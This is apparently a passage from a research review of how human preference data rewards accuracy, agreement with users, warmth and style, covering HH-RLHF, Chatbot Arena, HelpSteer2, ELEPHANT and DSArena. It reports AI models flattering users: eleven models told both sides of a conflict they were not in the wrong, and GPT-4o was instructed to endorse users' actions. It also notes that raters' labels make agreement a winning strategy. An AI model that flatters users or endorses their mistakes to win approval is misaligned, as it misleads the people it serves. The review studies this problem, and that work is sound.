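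Explaining a correction may matter as much as making it. The researchers also tested the reward model used to train Claude 2, which had learned partly from human labels. It scored the agreeing response above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction came with an explanation, the reward model usually scored the correction higher, though on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the agreeing response higher 45% of the time. The human raters saw only corrections with explanations, so their results may overstate how often raters would prefer a one-sentence correction.

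### Ratings in which helpfulness follows correctness

Annotators for two NVIDIA datasets seem to have valued factual accuracy highly. For *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had about 1,000 US annotators score responses from 0 to 4 on five qualities. Across 21,362 responses, helpfulness correlated at 0.94 with correctness, 0.50 with coherence, 0.18 with complexity and 0.06 with verbosity. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) also had annotators choose between the two responses to each prompt. The direction and strength of their choices correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness scores. So the responses annotators considered correct were nearly always the ones they considered helpful, and they preferred the helpful ones.

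Part of the correlation comes from how correctness is defined. Its full name is "Correctness/Completeness", and a response gets the top score only if it does the whole task and leaves out no necessary detail. A response can be entirely true and still score badly because it is incomplete or irrelevant. For a request such as a short story, the score mostly measures whether the response did what the user asked, which is close to what helpfulness means.

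A halo effect could inflate the correlation further. This is the tendency of an overall impression to colour judgements of separate qualities, and it is a risk here because the same annotator gave both scores. Suppose that helpfulness and correctness really have a correlation of ρ, and that the annotator's general liking for a response adds the same amount to both scores. If each quality has a variance of 1, and the liking has a variance of v and is unrelated to either, the correlation between the scores is

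(ρ + v) / (1 + v)

With a real correlation of 0.5, the scores would correlate at 0.75 if v is 1 and at 0.88 if v is 3. An annotator may therefore call a response correct because they like it, in which case perceived accuracy follows from preference instead of causing it.

Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers marked more factual errors in texts that were paired with the wrong request. These texts, included as an attention check, had been written by the same model for a different request. The mismatch made them irrelevant but no less true, and the instructions told crowdworkers to judge facts regardless of the request. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form a quick opinion of a response and then judge its details to fit that opinion.

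A halo effect can't easily explain the whole pattern in HelpSteer2, though. The same annotators also scored coherence, which is just as desirable, so a general impression should have raised its correlation with helpfulness too. That correlation was only 0.50, although coherence had less room to matter because most responses scored near the maximum. The annotators probably cared about correctness, but less than a correlation of 0.94 suggests.

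The correlation between helpfulness and correctness was 0.85 in the original HelpSteer dataset, lower than in HelpSteer2. Wang and colleagues suggest that once nearly every response is coherent, factual accuracy has more influence on how helpful a response seems. Less noise may also have contributed to the increase, since HelpSteer had one annotator per response, while HelpSteer2 had at least three, with outliers removed. Correctness and helpfulness scores also varied more in HelpSteer2, and wider variation tends to raise a correlation.

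HelpSteer2's instructions also directed annotators' attention to accuracy. Annotators had to score correctness for every response, could tick a box when a response failed to address a false premise, and were instructed to score a response that declines for lack of internet access higher than one that makes up facts. Chatbot Arena's voters receive no such guidance, and they penalised models for admitting limits. HelpSteer2 shows that trained annotators can put correctness first when the task directs their attention to it, but it doesn't show what people reward without that guidance.

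Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tried to make errors easier to catch in NVIDIA's next dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference*. They collected 40,476 comparisons from more than 6,400 annotators. Those who judged science and mathematics responses needed a relevant degree, and those who judged code needed software engineering experience. The researchers encouraged all annotators to check claims online but banned AI tools, whose mistakes the annotators might have repeated. If missed errors are the main problem, labels of this kind should reward accuracy more than ordinary crowdworkers' labels do. Testing this would require non-specialists' judgments of the same pairs, which the dataset lacks.

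### Accuracy in Arena votes

A much larger set of Arena votes provides better evidence about people without instructions. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, analysed 128,317 comparisons in English from the summer of 2024 and from April to July 2025. A language model, GLM 5.2, scored the factual accuracy of each response from 0 to 10 and was told to ignore style, length, tone and helpfulness. They then estimated how these scores affected votes, holding constant the model that wrote the response and thirteen features such as length, tables and emoji.

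Accuracy had the largest effect of anything they measured. Their estimates imply the following results for an average voter who doesn't reject both responses, when one has a perfect accuracy score of 10 and the other is less accurate but otherwise identical.

| Score of the less accurate response | Chance that the perfect response wins |
|---|---|
| 9 | 53% |
| 7 | 57% |
| 5 | 62% |
| 3 | 79% |
| 1 | 95% |

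This is strong evidence that voters take accuracy into account. Even without the statistical model, the response with the higher accuracy score won 58% of the time, and 64% when the two scores fell into different bands (low, middle or high).

The effect is concentrated at the bottom of the accuracy scale, however. A score of 6 or 7 allows for a minor error or an unsupported claim, and such flaws reduce a response's chance of winning only slightly. A response that scores 10 beats one that scores 7 only 57% of the time. That three-point gap is one standard deviation of accuracy, and a response that is longer by one standard deviation wins 60% of the time. Among fairly accurate responses, then, voters reward an ordinary difference in length slightly more than an ordinary difference in accuracy. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern, with a clear penalty for severe errors and none for minor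 ones, even though a different model marked the errors.

Raters could produce this shape by missing small errors, which are harder to notice, or by tolerating them, because they do less harm. In this sample, 40% of responses already had a perfect score. As models improve, more comparisons will be between two responses near the top of the scale, where votes are the weakest evidence of which one is more accurate.

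Voters also differ in how much weight they give accuracy. An estimated 16% give it none, while a voter at the 75th percentile gives it 1.6 times the average weight. The 16% estimate assumes that nobody prefers a less accurate answer. When Fradkin and colleagues dropped that assumption, a model in which 10% of voters mildly prefer less accurate responses fitted the data equally well. Some of the apparent variation between voters may come from the judge's mistakes. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.8, put 81% of responses in the same band as the first judge did, but it agreed with fewer than half of the first judge's middle scores.

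The accuracy score also reflects things other than accuracy. Responses that fail to address a factual question get a 0 or 1, so the steep penalty for the lowest scores may partly reflect not answering. For creative requests with nothing to verify, the judge scored consistency and whether the response followed instructions. These problems affect the size of the estimate but are unlikely to explain all of it. A response scored 7 still beats one scored 3 about 73% of the time, and neither score is given for failing to answer.

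### Citations that voters don't check

In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 12,652 votes in a version of Chatbot Arena for models that search the web. Responses with more citations tended to win. Citations could help voters catch errors, since they can open the cited page and compare, but they could also make a response look trustworthy enough that nobody checks.

For about 800 conversations, the researchers used a language model to split each response into claims and compare every claim with the page it cited. They then added the numbers of supporting, irrelevant and contradicting citations to a Bradley-Terry model. Supporting citations (coefficient 0.29) and irrelevant ones (0.27) each raised the odds of winning by roughly a third for every normalised unit of difference. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

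The voters apparently rewarded citations without checking what they supported, much as HH-RLHF raters had preferred responses with links that didn't work. They seem to have missed the irrelevant citations, since few people would knowingly value an irrelevant source as highly as a relevant one. But an irrelevant citation doesn't make a claim false, and some of the irrelevant pages were loosely related to claims that may well have been true. Responses that make many claims also tend to have more citations of every kind, so voters may have been rewarding thoroughness. The study shows that voters favored irrelevant citations about as much as relevant ones, but not that they prefer false claims with citations to true claims without them.

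In another experiment, Miroyan and colleagues entered Gemini 2.5 Pro in the ordinary Chatbot Arena both with and without web search, and hid the links in the version that searched. Over 544 comparisons, voters split almost evenly, with 143 votes for the version with search, 156 for the one without and 245 ties. On factual questions, they preferred the version with search. Something in the text must have persuaded them, and the researchers point to precise figures, dates and names. Searching should make a response more accurate as well as more precise, but nobody checked the answers, and voters might have liked the precision whether or not the details were correct.

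### Better charts against better statistics

*DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent test of a direct conflict, and uses models from that year, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. People upload their own data to the study's site and ask a question about it. Two AI agents each analyse the data and write a full report, and the user picks one without knowing which model wrote it. Over four months, 779 users cast 2,038 votes.

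Users could tick reasons for their choice, and did so in 1,751 votes. They ticked "More accurate" in 48.5% of these, compared with 60.9% for "More complete" and 31.8% for "Better charts". The 48.5% figure measures perceived accuracy, because a user can tick "More accurate" for a report that is wrong.

Sun and colleagues then had three language models judge 500 of the pairs. In 37 of them, the judges agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. Users chose the more correct report in only 15 of the 37 cases, or 40.5%. The three judges chose it in 25, 29 and 29 cases.

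Of the studies that set accuracy directly against an attractive feature, this one best supports the claim, but 37 pairs is a very small sample. A 95% interval for the users' rate runs from about 25% to 56%, so they may have been evenly split. The judges' higher rates are partly circular, because the judges also decided which report was more correct. Sun and colleagues add that automated judges can put too much weight on stated limitations and too little on useful insight. The users also knew their own data and what they needed from it.

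One of the disputed pairs involved a survival analysis, which estimates the time until an event happens. The user chose the report with stronger charts. All three judges preferred the other report, and two of them gave statistical reasons. The report they preferred accounted for subjects whose outcome was still unknown when the data ended, and it didn't treat the lack of a significant difference as proof that two groups were the same. A user without statistical training would probably not notice either point. Sun and colleagues suggest that people often look for the main findings instead of checking the methods.

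Missed errors alone could produce a result like 40.5%. Suppose users noticed the flaw in a quarter of the pairs and always rejected the flawed report, and in the remaining pairs chose the flawed report for its better charts four times out of five. The more correct report would win 25% + (75% × 20%) = 40% of the time. Users who noticed every flaw but still chose the flawed report 60% of the time would produce the same number. Researchers could find out which explanation is right by pointing out the flaw to users and asking them to vote again.

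## Agreement with the user's framing

Framing alignment is how far a response accepts the user's view of things. To measure it, a researcher has to read the user's message and the response together, because "Yes, that's right" can be a correct answer to one person and flattery to another.

Suppose a user writes that antibiotics clear up the flu, so they told their flatmate off for refusing to take any. The flatmate has stopped speaking to them, and the user feels awful and wants to know how to get him to apologise. A response could go along with this message in several ways. It could agree with the false claim that antibiotics work on the flu. It could accept the doubtful premise that the flatmate owes an apology, just by suggesting ways to get one. It could endorse the user's moral stance that the telling-off was fair. Or it could acknowledge the user's feelings by saying that the silence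 must be hard.

The claim about antibiotics can be checked in a medical textbook, but whether the telling-off was fair is a matter of judgment. The premise is easy to miss because both the user and the response can leave it unstated. A good response might acknowledge the user's feeling while rejecting everything else in the message. Counting every sympathetic or cooperative response as agreement would obscure these differences.

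Pleasing a user can require disagreeing with them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, give the example of someone who writes that they think they did something wrong. Telling them they did nothing wrong contradicts their stated belief but is probably what they hoped to hear.

Moral stances are the hardest to grade because there is no agreed correct answer. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) detects unprincipled agreement in models without needing one. The researchers took 1,591 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. In each case, the forum had sided with the person posting. GPT-4o then rewrote the story from the other person's point of view. A judge with a consistent view would side with only one party, whichever it was, but the eleven models tested told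 both parties they were not in the wrong in 48% of the conflicts, on average. The researchers ran this test on models but not on raters.

### When the user is right

Suppose instead that the user had written that antibiotics *don't* work on the flu, and had told the flatmate off for taking some. A response that agreed about antibiotics would then be accurate. Agreeing with the user's framing is therefore not good or bad in itself, and is sycophantic only when the facts or the situation call for correction.

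Bhattacharjee and colleagues built this distinction into their grading. An AI grader first labels each claim in the user's message as valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, religious or value-based, or unverifiable. It then rates the response's agreeability on a seven-point scale from strong challenge (0) to explicit validation (6), with clarifying questions and neutral responses in between. Leaving out a caveat the user needed counts as mild agreement.

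Combining the two judgements gives two kinds of error. *Inappropriate agreement* is a failure to challenge a claim that needs it, and *inappropriate pushback* is a strong challenge to a valid claim. Expressing sympathy alone counts as neither. A response can agree inappropriately without saying that the user is right. In one of the researchers' examples, a user asks how vaccines cause autism, and the response calls the science complex and still debated. This balanced-sounding answer treats a false premise as an open question.

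### A regression on HH-RLHF

Sharma and colleagues published the best-known evidence that preference labels reward agreement, before anyone had graded the labels in this way. They drew 15,000 random pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 compare the two responses in each pair on a list of features, such as politeness, truthfulness and relevance to the query. For each feature, GPT-4 either picked the response that showed more of it or rated the two about equal.

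The researchers used these answers as inputs to a Bayesian logistic regression, which gave each feature a weight. The weight is how much having more of that feature adds to the gap between the two responses' scores when the other features are equal. A Bayesian regression starts from a prior assumption about the weights and updates it with the data. Here the prior was a narrow distribution centred on zero, which means each feature was assumed equally likely to help or hurt, and its weight stayed small unless the data clearly supported a larger one. The result is a range of plausible values for each weight, which the researchers summarised from 6,000 samples.

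The regression predicted the rater's choice on 71.3% of held-out pairs. A 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same dataset was correct about 72% of the time. GPT-4's marks on a couple of dozen named features therefore predicted the labels almost as well as a large model that had learned from the full text.

Having more of any one feature changed a response's chance of winning by at most about 6 percentage points, from 50% to 56%, a weight of ln(56/44), or 0.24. The regression can still predict well because small weights add up. If ten features each add 0.1 in favour of one response, its chance of winning is 73%.

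Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was among the strongest predictors of the preference labels. People also tended to prefer truthful responses. To see how stable the ranking was, Sharma and colleagues reran the regression six times, leaving out a different sixth of the data each time, and then again with individual features removed. Matching the user stayed near the top in every run, though in some runs an authoritative and assertive style predicted the labels better.

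The study establishes that agreement helps, but three details of the method make its exact place in the ranking less informative. The reported effect combines two features, one for views the user stated and one for views the user implied, because the regression could not reliably separate them. The other features had one weight each, so the combined feature had an advantage. (Merging the two probably also explains why the paper gives the number of features as 23 in one place and 24 in another.)

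GPT-4 also compared the responses on a broad criterion, how well they agreed with the human's "preferences, biases, and beliefs". A vegetarian recipe, for example, matches the preference of a user who asked for one. Some of the effect may therefore be a reward for following instructions.

GPT-4 assigned all the marks, including those for truthfulness. The researchers checked some of the marks by hand and got similar results with Claude 2, but neither step rules out errors that the two models share. If GPT-4 recognised agreement more reliably than truth, the regression would underestimate the weight of truth relative to agreement.

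The regression allows a rough prediction for conflict pairs, in which one response matches the user's view and the other is more truthful. With everything else equal, the matching response's chance of winning depends on the weight of matching minus the weight of truthfulness. The weight of matching is at most about 0.24 and the weight of truthfulness is positive, so the matching response should win less than 56% of the time. If truthfulness had a weight of 0.15, for example, it would win 52% of the time. The regression therefore implies that the two responses have close to even chances. This prediction assumes that agreement is worth the same whether the user is right or wrong, and testing that requires examining cases where the user is wrong separately.

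### Small margins in three datasets

Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined this separately in October 2026. They sampled up to 50,000 examples each from HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, and kept those in which the user made at least one claim. That left 41,783 graded examples. For each choice among four responses in Community Alignment, they paired the chosen response with each of the other three.

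Their main measure is a margin, calculated as how often the preferred response was the more agreeable one minus how often it was the less agreeable one. The last column of the table gives the more agreeable response's win rate, excluding ties.

| Dataset | Preferred response more agreeable | Equal | Preferred response less agreeable | Margin (points) | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
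| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | 52% |

The labels in all three datasets favour the more agreeable response, though only barely in Community Alignment. In HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, it won about three times in five when the two responses differed in how much they agreed with the user. Unlike the regression, these figures don't hold other qualities constant. The two responses in an Arena pair usually come from different models, so the more agreeable one may also have been longer, clearer or more accurate.

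The grader's judgements are noisy as well. On a test set of 299 responses, it matched the majority of three human annotators 92% of the time, and all 24 of its errors were responses it wrongly flagged for inappropriate agreement. Preference pairs were harder to grade. When the researchers regraded pairs from HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena with two other models, any two of the three graders agreed on which response was more agreeable, or that neither was, only 54% to 61% of the time.

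The three graders agreed more closely on the overall margins than on individual judgements. Their margins ranged from 7.1 to 10.6 points for HH-RLHF, 8.6 to 10.2 for Chatbot Arena and 1.5 to 3.4 for Community Alignment. Random errors would pull a margin towards zero, so the true preference for agreement could be somewhat stronger than measured.

### True claims and false ones

The overall margins include both users who were right and users who were wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also report margins for selected groups of conversations, defined by the topic of the claims and the strength of the evidence for them.

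| Claims in the conversation | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Invalid, factual | Not reported | Not reported | +10.1 (US raters only) |

The researchers conclude that the preference for agreement is often largest where agreement is appropriate, which weakens the idea that raters generally teach models to flatter. The row for valid factual claims supports this conclusion, because raters who prefer a response that confirms something true are rewarding both accuracy and agreement.

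Chatbot Arena fits that conclusion less well. Its largest margin in the table, +23.4, is for invalid claims in moral or interpersonal conversations, where agreement is usually a mistake. "Invalid" here means factually wrong, and claims that rest on values have a separate label. A conversation with several claims gets the label of its worst one. The group therefore seems to contain conversations about moral or personal matters in which the user got a fact wrong, which is different from holding a bad moral opinion.

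The +23.4 may also be imprecise. Bhattacharjee and colleagues say only that each reported group has more than 100 comparisons. With 200 comparisons, a 95% interval would extend about 10 points in either direction. Arena's margin would still be well above zero, but the small differences in the same row, +3.4 and −2.3, could easily be due to chance.

The margin on invalid factual claims is the figure closest to this report's question. Bhattacharjee and colleagues give it only for the American raters in Community Alignment, where it is +10.1 points over 375 comparisons, and not for HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena or Community Alignment as a whole. The preferred response was more agreeable in 29.3% of these comparisons and less agreeable in 19.2%, so the more agreeable response won 60% of the time when the two differed.

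For *valid* factual claims, the same American raters had a margin of only +3.4. The margin for invalid claims was about three times as large, mostly because there were fewer ties. The responses were equally agreeable in 80% of the comparisons about valid claims and in 52% of those about invalid ones. When the responses differed, the more agreeable one won 59% of the time if the user was right and 60% if the user was wrong. These raters apparently favoured agreement to the same degree in both cases, as one would expect if they seldom knew or checked whether the claim was true.

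That is the study's most direct support for the claim, but the 375 comparisons come from only about 125 choices, because each choice among four responses yields three pairs. The 95% interval for the margin would run from about +3 to +17 if all the comparisons were independent, and from about −2 to +22 if the three pairs from each choice carried no more information than one.

A larger body of evidence comes from Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who counted the pairs in which only one response agreed inappropriately and the pairs in which only one pushed back inappropriately. For each kind of error, dividing their figures gives the win rate of the response with the error.

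| Dataset | Win rate of a response that agrees inappropriately | Win rate of a response that pushes back inappropriately |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 58% | 41% |
| Chatbot Arena | 55% | 26% |
| Community Alignment | 50% | 39% |

The middle column is the closest these datasets come to a test on conflict pairs, and it covers more than 2,000 pairs in each. Raters did not penalise inappropriate agreement in any dataset, and they mildly rewarded it in two. The column includes unsupported and distorted claims as well as false ones, so it doesn't measure factual accuracy alone. The response without the error may also have had other faults, such as refusing to help.

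Raters objected much more clearly to unwarranted correction. In Chatbot Arena, a response that wrongly challenged a valid claim lost about three times in four, while one that agreed with a false claim won slightly more often than not. Together, these results make agreement the safest choice for a model that can't tell whether a user's claim is true, even though the voters may have had good reason to punish the bad corrections.

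### Users who want to hear yes

The margins also depend on how the user asked. The grader recorded each user's openness to feedback as low if they were defensive, treated the matter as settled or signaled that they wanted validation, and as high if they invited criticism.

When a user with low openness made a valid claim, the margin was +21.8 in Chatbot Arena, +19.3 in HH-RLHF and +8.6 in Community Alignment. When the user had high openness, the margins fell to +13.4, +13.9 and +3.2. When a user with low openness made a contested claim, the margins were +18.8, +19.5 and +6.2, although a balanced answer would usually serve that user better.

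When users were wrong but open to criticism, Arena voters instead leaned slightly against the more agreeable response (−3.5), while HH-RLHF raters (+6.7) and Community Alignment raters (+4.1) still leaned towards it. Arena voters judge answers to their own questions, so someone who asks to be corrected may well reward a correction. Arena also has the largest share of users with low openness among the three datasets, so its labels include many choices by people who had already made up their minds.

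High stakes did not make raters consistently more careful. As the potential harm rose from low to high, the margin grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena, fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF, and stayed close to zero in Community Alignment. Anthropic collected HH-RLHF to train models to be harmless as well as helpful, which might explain the fall.

### Validation, indirectness and accepted premises

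*ELEPHANT* uses a broader idea of agreement, which it calls social sycophancy. The idea draws on the sociologist Erving Goffman's concept of *face*, the image of themselves that people want to keep up in front of others. A response can protect a user's face by affirming the user, as a friend does by saying "anyone would have done the same", or by avoiding anything that might challenge them, as a friend does by changing the subject.

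The researchers had GPT-4o make three yes-or-no judgements about each response in the preference data. *Validation* means expressing understanding of or concern for the user's feelings. *Indirectness* means making suggestions instead of telling the user what to do. *Framing* means working within the question's premise without challenging it.

The researchers first looked at about 1,400 requests for personal advice in three collections: PRISM, LMSys (from the organisation that started Chatbot Arena) and UltraFeedback. Preferred responses were validating 38% of the time, against 33% for rejected ones, and indirect 58% of the time, against 54%. Preferred and rejected responses did not differ significantly on framing. The gaps are small even though, in PRISM and UltraFeedback, the researchers compared only the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one, which favours large gaps. UltraFeedback's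 scores come from GPT-4, not from people, but it supplied only 99 of the requests.

In a sample of 10,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, framing again made no difference overall, since 55% of the preferred responses and 55% of the rejected ones accepted the premise. But two large and opposite effects cancel out in that average.

| HH-RLHF pairs | Accepts the premise: preferred / rejected | Indirect: preferred / rejected | Validating: preferred / rejected |
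|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful half | 79% / 60% | 45% / 51% | 4% / 4% |
| Harmless half | 31% / 49% | 49% / 31% | 6% / 4% |

In the helpful half, preferred responses accepted the user's premise far more often than dispreferred ones, but in the harmless half, where "preferred" means less harmful, they accepted it far less often. *ELEPHANT* attributes the second result to refusals, which are common in that half. For example, a response that refuses to explain how to pick a neighbour's lock rejects the premise that it should help.

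The 19-point gap in the helpful half is large, but it is weak evidence of sycophancy. Most requests for help contain no mistake. If a user asks how to remove a wine stain, a response with instructions accepts the premise, and one that questions whether the stain matters challenges it. Raters are sensible to prefer the instructions. *ELEPHANT* did not record whether the premises in these pairs deserved a challenge, so its result doesn't show whether raters preferred flattery or just wanted an answer.

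Its measure of validation is similarly limited, because "I'm sorry to hear this" counts as validating whether or not the response goes on to correct the user. The advice data therefore show that raters slightly prefer responses that acknowledge feelings, but not that they prefer responses that endorse mistakes.

### How people rate an AI that takes their side

Preference datasets record choices between responses that differ in many ways. Cheng, Lee and colleagues instead controlled whether an AI took the user's side and asked people to rate the AI.

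In their first experiment on users, 804 people each read about one of four real conflicts from the same Reddit forum. The forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had said they weren't. Participants imagined themselves as the poster. Half then read a version of GPT-4o's original verdict, and half read one that GPT-4o had rewritten to say they were in the wrong, using the arguments of the forum's top comment.

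In the second experiment, 800 people talked to GPT-4o for eight rounds about a conflict from their own lives. For one group, the model had hidden instructions to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and for the other, it had hidden instructions to treat them as the opposite.

Participants rated the response that took their side about 9% higher in quality in both experiments. They trusted the AI more and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. They also became more convinced they had been right and less willing to apologise or make amends. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published a later version of the study in *Science* under the same title, covering three experiments with 2,405 participants.

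Converting the difference in ratings to an approximate win rate allows a comparison with the preference datasets. In the live chats, the supportive AI's average quality rating was 0.46 points higher than the critical AI's on a seven-point scale. The reported margin of error implies that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. A randomly chosen rating of the supportive AI would then beat a randomly chosen rating of the critical one about 59% of the time. The more agreeable response has the same win rate in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. The match is partly luck, since each participant saw only one AI instead of choosing between two, but it suggests that the preference is similarly modest.

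The first experiment also helps separate agreement from warmth, because the researchers wrote each verdict in two styles, one machine-like and one like a close friend's. Taking the user's side raised quality ratings apart from any effect of style.

Participants apparently didn't notice that the AI was being partial. Those who talked to the supportive version described it as objective, fair or honest about as often as those who talked to the critical one. In the previous section's terms, this looks more like a missed error than a tolerated one. If participants had recognised the flattery, they might have discounted it.

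The live experiment has an important weakness as a test of accuracy. The researchers instructed its critical AI to condemn users whatever they had done, and deliberately asked participants for ambiguous conflicts. Some participants had presumably behaved well and were wrongly condemned, in which case their low ratings were fair. The experiment shows that people prefer approval to condemnation, but it did not include a balanced response for comparison. The first experiment avoids this problem because the forum had judged the conflicts independently, though its verdicts are still opinions.

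### Why the studies give different answers

Across the studies, raters on average somewhat favor responses that agree with the user. The win rates for these responses are also similar, usually only between 50% and 60%. The results differ on whether raters favor agreement when the user is wrong, and on how much this varies between datasets.

HH-RLHF helps to explain the first difference because Sharma and colleagues, Bhattacharjee and colleagues and *ELEPHANT* all analysed it. They used the same labels, so neither the raters nor the passage of time can account for the contrast between their results. Matching the user's views adds at most 6 points in the regression. Accepting the premise is 19 points more common in preferred responses than in rejected ones in the helpful half, but equally common in both over the whole sample. These numbers come from different definitions, parts of the dataset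 and controls. The 19-point gap comes from the broader definition, which counts ordinary help as acceptance.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues used the same definition and grader for all three datasets, so the contrast between the datasets needs another explanation. Community Alignment's margin was near zero, unlike the other two. Having raters from five countries doesn't seem to be the reason, because the margin was just as small among its English-language examples (+0.7). Its instructions to rely on one's own values and its deliberately varied responses may both have mattered.

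The subject of the conversations probably mattered too. About 37% of the Community Alignment examples involved the user's view of themselves, compared with 13% in HH-RLHF and 10% in Chatbot Arena, and raters often disliked agreement on that subject. The margin was −7.7 when users made unsupported claims about themselves, and −14.2 among American raters when such claims were contested. When users made false factual claims, the same American raters favoured the more agreeable response about as much as raters overall did in the other two datasets.

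Time is the hardest of the three explanations to test. Community Alignment is the newest dataset and has the smallest margin, which could mean people have grown wary of flattery from chatbots. But participants in the 2025 experiments still preferred an AI that took their side, and no study has had raters judge the same pairs in different years.

Who the rater is may matter more than when they rated. Crowdworkers in the misconception experiment usually rejected someone else's false beliefs, whereas Li and colleagues found that Arena voters rewarded support for their own opinions. Showing the same pairs to the people who wrote the messages and to strangers could settle how much of this difference comes from having a stake in the answer.

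## Politeness, warmth and confidence

The evidence on agreement doesn't settle whether raters reward politeness, because a response can contradict a user politely or agree with them rudely. People also use the word "polite" for several qualities that researchers measure separately. Suppose a user asks how long hard-boiled eggs keep in the fridge. A chatbot could state the fact plainly or in any of five other ways.

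| What changes | Answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing (plain version) | Hard-boiled eggs keep in the fridge for up to a week. |
| Politeness | Thank you for asking. Hard-boiled eggs keep in the fridge for up to a week. Please let me know if I can help with anything else. |
| Warmth | It's horrible to worry that your lunch might make you ill. Hard-boiled eggs keep in the fridge for up to a week. |
| Positive sentiment | Great news! Hard-boiled eggs keep in the fridge for up to a week! |
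| Assertiveness | There is no doubt about this. Hard-boiled eggs keep in the fridge for up to a week. |
| Length and formatting | **Storage guide.** Food: hard-boiled eggs. Place: the fridge. Time: up to a week. |

Politeness here means the usual courtesies, such as thanks and offers of help. Warmth is concern for the user's feelings. Positive sentiment is a cheerful tone, which doesn't require interest in the user. All six answers are equally accurate, but the polite one is more than twice as long as the plain one, so a rater who chose it might have liked its politeness or its length. Real responses mix these qualities even more.

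Confidence is more closely connected to accuracy than politeness or warmth is. "I think they keep for about a week, but I'm not sure" gives the same fact as "They keep for about a week", with a warning that it may be wrong. The warning is useful if the chatbot often gets such questions wrong, and misleading if it doesn't.

### Politeness in HH-RLHF

Oprea and Bâra (2026) test the politeness part of the claim most directly, in *Preference learning in shades of gray*. They counted politeness markers in HH-RLHF responses and found a correlation of about −0.007 with whether raters chose a response. For positive or negative sentiment, the correlation was 0.017. Because half of the responses are chosen and half are rejected, the correlation equals half the difference between the two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. Chosen responses therefore had about 0.014 standard deviations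 fewer politeness markers than rejected ones, which is practically no difference.

Counting markers is a crude way to measure politeness. Oprea and Bâra don't list the markers they used, but such lists usually contain words like "please", "thank you" and "sorry". Counting these words misses rudeness, as well as courtesy that depends on phrasing, such as "you might find it easier to start with the second step". A curt refusal can also score as more polite because it contains "sorry".

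Two features of the analysis might have hidden a real effect. It combines the helpful and harmless halves of HH-RLHF, where raters can have opposite preferences, as they did about accepting the user's premise. The texts also seem to include the earlier conversation, which both responses in a pair share. Markers in this shared text add variation unrelated to the rater's choice, which shrinks the correlation. If the shared text tripled the standard deviation, a correlation of 0.15 would fall to about 0.05, still well above −0.007. A strong preference for these markers is therefore unlikely.

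Sharma and colleagues' measure of politeness avoids some of these problems. In the regression described in the previous section, GPT-4 compared whole responses, so it could take phrasing into account. Their chart ranks the 23 features by how much each improves a response's chance of winning. "Truthful" is fifth, "friendly" is 16th and "polite" is 20th.

"Authoritative" and "empathetic" rank second and third, just below matching the user's beliefs. The question to GPT-4 described authoritative responses as confident, commanding or forceful, with the caveat that they "may not adequately express nuance". HH-RLHF raters therefore seem to have rewarded a style that, by that definition, may lack nuance. Empathetic responses were those that showed an understanding of the user's emotional state.

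Politeness may matter slightly more than its rank of 20th suggests. The regression estimates its effect with friendliness and empathy held equal, so any preference raters have for a generally kind manner is split among the three. Anthropic also wanted its model to be polite at all times, so most pairs may have contained two polite responses. In that case, politeness could rarely have affected the choice, and the regression's prior would have kept the weight on politeness near zero.

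The result for empathy appears to conflict with *ELEPHANT*, which found that 4% of preferred responses and 4% of rejected responses in the helpful half of HH-RLHF validated the user's feelings. But GPT-4 could judge one response more empathetic than another even when neither contained explicit sympathy, whereas *ELEPHANT* only recorded whether each response validated the user's feelings. Since so few did, it could hardly have detected a preference for slightly warmer wording. *ELEPHANT* did find a small difference between preferred and rejected responses to requests for personal advice, where warmth is more relevant.

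### Length and formatting in Arena votes

Chatbot Arena's operators have measured the effects of style because they want to rank models by substance. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced an adjustment called style control. The ordinary ranking explains each vote by the strengths of the two models. Style control adds terms for differences between the two responses:

score gap = difference in model strength + γ₁ × difference in length + γ₂ × difference in lists + …

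The regression estimates each coefficient γ from the votes. LMSYS calculates the difference in length as (length A − length B) / (length A + length B), then normalises it so that the coefficients are comparable. Because of the division by total length, 20 extra tokens (words or pieces of words) matter a lot when the other answer has only 20, and very little when it has 500.

*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) added emoji and tone as features. Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted the tone of each chatbot's responses into five categories, from very negative to very positive. The last column below uses the 2025 coefficients to give the chance that a response beats one from an equally strong model if it has one normalised unit more of the feature and everything else is equal.

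| Feature | Coefficient, 2024 | Coefficient, 2025 | Chance of winning, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.238 | 55.9% |
| Headings | 0.024 | 0.029 | 50.7% |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.020 | 50.5% |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.014 | 50.3% |
| Emoji | Not included | −0.004 | 49.9% |
| Very positive tone | Not included | 0.029 | 50.7% |
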